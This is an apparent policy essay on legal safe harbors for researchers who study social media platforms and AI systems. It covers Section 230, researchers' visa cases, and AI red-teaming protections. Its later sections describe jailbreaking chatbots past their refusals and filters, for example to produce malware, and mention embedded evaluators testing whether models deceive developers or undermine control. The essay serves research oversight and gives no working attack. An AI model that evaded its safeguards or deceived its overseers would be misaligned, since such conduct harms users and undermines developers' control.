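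By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is a small number for a whole continent, but the system is less than seven months old and may improve. Hogan Lovells reports that industry stakeholders fear "fishing expeditions", meaning broad requests with no clear research question. Researchers answer that they can't precisely describe a risk nobody has found yet. Scraping avoids this dispute because researchers can look at public posts without first persuading anyone that there is something to find.

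Legally requiring platforms to give researchers access has helped most with the fear that platforms will withdraw it arbitrarily. The European Commission has fined X €120 million, partly over researcher access, and has preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach. A US safe harbor would include no power to compel access. It also couldn't give researchers some of what Goanta and Iamnitchi wanted, such as TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The EU's experience therefore supports the Institute's position that researchers need both disclosure from platforms and the freedom to collect data themselves.

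### Section 230 and the two routes

Farid Johnson presented the safe harbor as one part of her answer to what Congress should do about Section 230. Congress passed that law in 1996, after two court decisions suggested that an online service was more likely to be liable for users' posts if it curated them. The law therefore protects services both when they carry users' posts and when they remove material in good faith.

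Farid Johnson opposes repealing Section 230 because she thinks platforms would remove the wrong speech. The First Amendment protects most hateful or misleading posts, so platforms could keep publishing them after repeal. But it does not protect defamation, and a platform with millions of users can't determine whether each accusation is true, so its safest course would be to delete accusations, including true ones about powerful people. In a 2026 op-ed for The Hill, she added that small platforms would be least able to bear the cost of increased liability.

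She also told the senators that Section 230 does not protect harmful design decisions that aren't expressive. In Lemmon v. Snap, a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that allegedly encouraged users to drive too fast. But Bergman described a 12-year-old girl whom Snapchat's friend recommendations had connected to a man who later raped her, and said a court had dismissed the case because of Section 230. Even so, he did not ask for full repeal.

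Farid Johnson proposed three sets of rules as an alternative to repealing Section 230. One would make platforms more transparent, mainly through the researcher safe harbor. Another would limit the personal data they collect and sell. The last would require interoperability, so that users could leave a platform and still reach their contacts there. Congress could enact these rules directly or make Section 230's protection conditional on complying with them.

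In her written testimony, she favors enacting the rules directly, because they would then also cover companies and situations that Section 230 does not. But she sees some logic in imposing duties on platforms that grew so large under the law's protection, and she told Senator Ted Cruz that conditions were the best way to amend the law. In the op-ed, Farid Johnson (2026) accepted either route, writing that platforms "would have little choice" but to comply.

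For the safe harbor in particular, enacting it directly seems much better than making it a condition of Section 230 immunity. Suppose Facebook's immunity depended on leaving qualifying researchers alone, and it sued one anyway. Unless Congress also gave the researcher a defense, they would still have to fight the suit. Facebook would face the penalty in an unrelated case, where a person suing it over a user's post could argue that it had forfeited its immunity. The condition also wouldn't restrain federal prosecutors, who don't rely on Section 230 immunity.

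Critics also object to conditional immunity more generally. According to Techdirt's *Why Section 230 'Reform' Effectively Means Section 230 Repeal*, Section 230 is valuable mainly because it ends lawsuits early and cheaply. If a platform must first litigate whether it has met a condition, it has already lost most of that benefit. The essay's example is Veoh, a YouTube competitor that won a copyright case under a different law, one with conditions, but went out of business because of the legal costs. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, gave the committee the same example.

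Farid Johnson told Senator Jacky Rosen that the conditions should apply only to "the very largest platforms". This would spare smaller platforms like Veoh, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Meta can afford the lawyers, but if it were unsure of its immunity, it would still have a reason to delete risky accusations. Farid Johnson makes the same argument against repeal, and it applies most strongly to the platforms that most people use. Congress could reduce the problem by having a regulator certify compliance in advance, though she does not propose this in her testimony.

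Farid Johnson's conditions are at least easier to defend than many others, because none of them concerns which posts a platform carries, so deleting posts would not help it comply. Danielle Citron, a law professor, proposed making immunity depend on "reasonable content moderation practices", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2021). A platform might respond to such a rule by deleting anything doubtful. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* makes this criticism of a current bill on cyberstalking and deepfakes, and recommends transparency requirements that would let researchers study recommendation systems.

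Techdirt also objects that mandatory transparency reports would violate the First Amendment by forcing platforms to explain their editorial decisions. When Senator Deb Fischer asked about this, Farid Johnson said that courts generally uphold requirements to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a service, provided the requirements don't unduly burden speech. A duty to explain millions of individual removals might well fail that test. The safe harbor would not raise the same problem because it would not require platforms to tell researchers anything.

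### When the threat comes from the government

At the same hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt attacked the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had studied disinformation, as part of a "censorship regime". He said it had flagged posts so that the Biden administration could press companies to remove them. Keller rejected this account and said academics had a First Amendment right to tell both the government and the platforms what they thought. By then the Observatory had wound down. It had lost its funding and leadership during a House investigation and private lawsuits, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

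That case is about immigration. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans, and the State Department later extended the policy to people who work on misinformation and content moderation. In December, after the EU fined X, Rubio barred five people from the country, including Imran Ahmed, the chief executive of CCDH, which X had sued for scraping. Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident living in the United States, and Rubio also declared him deportable. The department cited CCDH's research and its campaigns to get advertisers and platforms to act on it.

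The coalition that sued formed in 2022 in response to Facebook's treatment of the Ad Observer team, and represents about 500 researchers and organizations. It told the court that some noncitizen members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public. The government replied that the coalition had suffered no injury and that the policy was aimed at noncitizens who help foreign governments censor Americans, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). On July 14, 2026, the judge suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment by penalizing a viewpoint. He clarified the scope of that order in November, according to the docket on the *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* page of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which helps represent the coalition.

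The safe harbor would not have protected Ahmed or the Observatory, because a visa refusal, a deportation order or a congressional subpoena is not a legal claim over collecting data. Its conditions might even put noncitizen researchers at greater risk. To qualify, they would have to intend to inform the public, and publishing attracts officials' attention.

The proposal also relies on the executive branch to write its rules. Keller told the senators that the FTC, which would write them under the Institute's draft, was already enforcing supposedly neutral laws in a highly politicized way. An agency whose leaders regarded misinformation research as censorship could set privacy requirements that few projects would meet. Coons's amendment would limit that power somewhat by leaving less for regulators to define.

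## Extending the case to research on AI systems

Farid Johnson has also supported legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems. Her commentary, *Responsible AI Regulation: Supporting Independent Researchers*, is undated, but she wrote it the week the paper it welcomes came out, in March 2025. The commentary is under 400 words long and mostly summarizes the paper.

That paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, has 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. As Farid Johnson describes it, people who find flaws in general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, have no legal protection and no good way to send their findings to everyone affected. Many report nothing as a result, and others tell only one developer, even when the same flaw affects several companies' products.

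The authors want governments to require AI companies to offer safe harbors to safety researchers. They also ask for official guidance on third-party evaluation, meaning tests by people who don't work for the developer, and for a central system to distribute flaw reports. When governments buy AI systems, the authors want them to give priority to those evaluated by third parties.

Farid Johnson says these recommendations build on the Institute's platform proposal, but she does not discuss how AI research differs from platform research. She mentions that the authors studied how people disclose AI flaws, but does not estimate how many flaws go unreported or how often fear of a lawsuit is the reason. Those estimates matter because a safe harbor would solve only part of the problem. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats five companies' chatbots could be safe from lawsuits and still not know whom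 to tell at four of them.

### The 2024 proposal

About a year earlier, in March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, which its organizers announced on the Knight Institute's blog. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the letter, cites the Institute's platform proposal as a model and warns that AI companies could repeat what social media companies had done to researchers. (Red teaming means attacking a system to expose its flaws.) One of the paper's 23 authors, Arvind Narayanan, was also among the researchers on whose behalf the Institute had written to Facebook in 2018.

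Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of popular AI systems prohibited much of the research that had exposed the systems' flaws, including jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce something its developer has trained it to refuse. The authors knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. In one public case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

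This evidence has much the same strengths and weaknesses as the evidence about platforms. The suspensions happened, but nobody knows how much research they prevented. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on conversations with people who had chosen to do safety research, and so missed anyone too worried to start. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

There is less evidence of lawsuits. The authors' examples of legal threats against researchers come mostly from computer security. Their example from generative AI is OpenAI's allegation, in response to a copyright suit by the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. This shows that a developer was willing to make the accusation, although the newspaper was already suing it.

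### Protection from lawsuits and from suspension

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two commitments, the first of which is a legal safe harbor. A company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA, the federal law against unauthorized access to computers. It would waive any terms that forbid the research. It would also give up claims under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technological locks on copyrighted works. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

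The second is a technical safe harbor, a commitment not to suspend or block the accounts of good-faith researchers. A company could not restrict research because the findings might hurt its interests. It would offer an appeals process and restore any account it had wrongly closed.

The technical safe harbor matters more for AI than it would for social media. Many social media posts are open to anyone, so a researcher who loses an account can sometimes keep working. Most leading chatbots require an account, and other people can't see the answers a particular user gets. A company may therefore end a study by closing the researcher's account, without threatening to sue, and the Institute's platform proposal would not prevent this.

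Researchers can avoid the problem by studying open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues say this is one reason so much safety research used Meta's Llama models. But results from Llama may not hold for ChatGPT, and researchers often also want to test the filters and other safeguards around a commercial chatbot.

In return for protection, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If they came across such data by accident, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

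### Would the platform bill cover a chatbot?

The Knight Institute's draft defines a platform as a service that "facilitates public interactions between two or more users". A person talking to ChatGPT is one user, and the conversation is private, so the draft almost certainly would not cover ChatGPT. The FTC could not fix this by regulation, because the draft lets the agency define which information and methods qualify, but not what counts as a platform.

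This would produce an odd result for CCDH, which has tested ChatGPT using accounts that posed as 13-year-olds. CCDH could not have claimed the safe harbor for that study, but it could have if it had used similar accounts to see which videos YouTube recommends, even though both studies are about what a popular product shows to children.

Some AI products are harder to classify. X users can ask the company's chatbot, Grok, questions in public posts, and it replies publicly. Because X is clearly a platform under the draft, a researcher who scraped these public replies would probably qualify. A researcher who asked Grok the same questions in a private chat probably would not, because the answers would not be public.

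The 2023 version of PATA and Coons's 2025 amendment would not help either, because both cover only services devoted mainly to users' content. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) concluded in a memo to Congress, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, that PATA's safe harbor likely excluded the major generative AI services, and they asked Congress to include them.

Adding chatbots to the definition would not be enough, because other conditions in the Institute's draft suit AI research poorly. The draft would let researchers use the information they collect only to inform the general public. But someone who learns how to make a chatbot explain nerve agents should tell the developer first, and perhaps never publish the method. Read strictly, the draft would forbid that private report. The draft's ban on giving data to the government could also stop a researcher from warning an agency about a dangerous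 model.

### Copying posts and provoking answers

These conditions fit AI research badly because the risks differ. A scraper copies things people have already written, so the main danger is to their privacy, which the Institute's draft covers with detailed rules. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot makes it produce something new, which may contain no personal information but could still be dangerous. The prompt could be dangerous too, because other people could use it. An AI safe harbor therefore depends much more on rules about who learns of a flaw and when.

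The CFAA may apply differently too. A subscriber who tricks a chatbot into writing malware is using a permitted service for a purpose its owner forbids. After the Supreme Court's *Van Buren* ruling, the forbidden purpose alone probably does not make this a violation. But a developer could argue that the model's refusals and filters are gates that the researcher broke through. This resembles the unsettled question about CAPTCHAs, except that a CAPTCHA guards pages anyone could read by hand, while a filter is meant to keep the answer from everyone. Longpre and colleagues say only that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complex.

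### A defense in court or a duty on companies

The Institute's draft would give researchers a defense whether or not a platform agreed to it. A voluntary promise is weaker, because the company writes it and can change it. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. That gives little assurance to a researcher whose findings have just embarrassed the company. Longpre and colleagues considered the most important condition of a legal safe harbor to be that companies not have this discretion.

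According to the 2024 memo, several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government made them. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) therefore said policymakers should mandate safe harbors if companies did not adopt them. Farid Johnson's commentary also describes a requirement that companies offer protection, a different legal tool from the one she presented to Congress for platforms.

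A large advantage of a duty on companies is that it could cover account suspensions, but somebody would have to enforce it. If a company offered a grudging safe harbor, or suspended a researcher anyway, the researcher would need a regulator to act or a right to sue. A bar on legal claims needs no regulator once the law and its definitions are in place, because the researcher can raise it as a defense when a company sues.

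Neither a promise by companies nor a duty on them would bind prosecutors. A promise might still help under the CFAA, because access that a company has permitted is hard to prosecute as unauthorized. It would not help a researcher who tested whether an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, because generating the image may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues say that guaranteed protection from criminal charges may require a statute. A law that served AI researchers well would probably need to bar certain legal claims and limit account suspensions, which would make it more ambitious than the Institute's bill.

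### People who only pretend to be researchers

AI companies ban jailbreaking partly because some people who try it want to use the model's answers to do harm. If researchers could jailbreak models freely, anyone the company caught could claim to be a researcher. Facebook raised a similar objection in 2018, but the danger may be greater with AI models, since one person with working instructions for a weapon could do enormous harm.

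Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what the person did, and a court could examine that afterward. Someone who hid a flaw from the developer, or published it immediately, would have broken the disclosure rules. Anything already illegal would stay illegal. This seems a good answer as long as the protection is only from lawsuits. A person planning an attack is unlikely to worry about breach of contract, and would gain little from a defense that requires them to report what they found.

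The answer is less convincing for account suspensions. If a company had to keep an account open until it established that the owner was dishonest, the owner might get the dangerous information in the meantime. Longpre and colleagues accept that exemptions from moderation may need review in advance, or at least after a disputed suspension. They suggest that universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers. Each organization would be responsible for misuse by the researchers it vouched for, and would have its own access keys so that a company could trace the misuse to it.

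This is sensible, but it gives up the Institute's principle of protecting people without credentials, since a retired engineer would need a sponsor. A university responsible for misuse might also turn down the riskiest projects, which may be the ones most worth doing. The authors warn that companies might work with only a few partners. Their alternative, an independently reviewed appeal, is open to anyone, but researchers can use it only after losing their accounts.

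The 2024 memo also says that safety testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. This claim is too strong. A well-funded intelligence agency might find a jailbreak by itself, but publishing the jailbreak would also give it to people who could not have found it. The confidentiality period reduces this risk if the developer can fix the flaw before publication. It helps much less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't update copies people have already downloaded.

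Refusing to protect outside testing has drawbacks too. In 2026, days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to it, citing national security. Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous and said rival models could do the same. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute. Outside researchers could have checked the claim about rival models, but only if the companies that made those models let them try the technique.

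### What companies and lawmakers offered by late 2026

The 2025 brief by Klyman and colleagues reviewed seven developers and found that none comprehensively protected outside research. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic work on model safety. Anthropic had started paying for new jailbreaks that worked broadly and exposed high-risk weaknesses, such as those involving biological weapons or cyberattacks. Cohere allowed researchers to stress-test its models if they disclosed their findings, but made no explicit legal promise. Other protections covered almost only traditional security flaws, such as breaking into another person's account.

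The review began with models as old as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and companies often revise their terms, so it is a poor guide to the exact wording at the end of 2026. But it shows how selective these protections can be. A company that pays for certain jailbreaks learns about the flaws it has chosen to focus on, but the same program may not protect an artist investigating copyright or a sociologist who suspects that a chatbot gives worse advice to some groups.

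US lawmakers have focused on making AI developers accountable to the government or to official auditors. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety frameworks. Under the Great American AI Act, proposed in Congress by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, private organizations licensed as verifiers would check the most powerful models and report to a federal body at least twice a year. Hadfield, who helped develop the idea behind the bill and supports it, says a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. Verifiers could have far more authority than outside researchers, but the bill as she describes it does nothing for people without a license.

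Campaigners have had similar priorities. In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to require independent audits of AI models, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter named whistleblower protections among other measures worth considering, but not protection for outside researchers.

Security researchers who use AI as a tool have a related complaint. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for good-faith hackers, found that all ten bills regulated developers and none had a safe harbor for AI-assisted security work. Even if a state added one, it might protect someone who used a chatbot to test a bank's website but not someone who tested the chatbot itself.

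### Evaluators whom the companies choose

Companies have meanwhile given a few outsiders much deeper access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR evaluators took part, and Anthropic could not veto what they published.

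OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both projects are shorter than the research group GovAI had recommended. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for continuous assessments, with reports at least every quarter. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

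These evaluators can study material that outsiders could not get access to under any safe harbor. Apollo is due to examine unreleased models, training data and records of how OpenAI's monitoring systems performed. A researcher with an ordinary account sees only the finished product, and could not tell whether training had rewarded a model for deceiving people.

But the company can withhold some of what evaluators learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, according to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers knew evidence was missing but could not check it. At OpenAI, Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless the company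 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

The terms seem to be improving. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. Under the November agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Still, the evaluators had to negotiate these rights, and a company that dislikes the results could offer worse terms next time or choose another evaluator. Researchers who relied on Facebook's CrowdTangle were similarly dependent on the company.

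An outside researcher with legal protection would see much less than the embedded teams but would not need the company to approve the research question. The embedded teams mostly study whether models deceive their developers and whether the developers would notice. Few of them are likely to spend their limited time on whether an image generator copies artists' work or what a chatbot tells a 13-year-old about dieting. Anyone with an account can investigate those questions, but the company can close the account.
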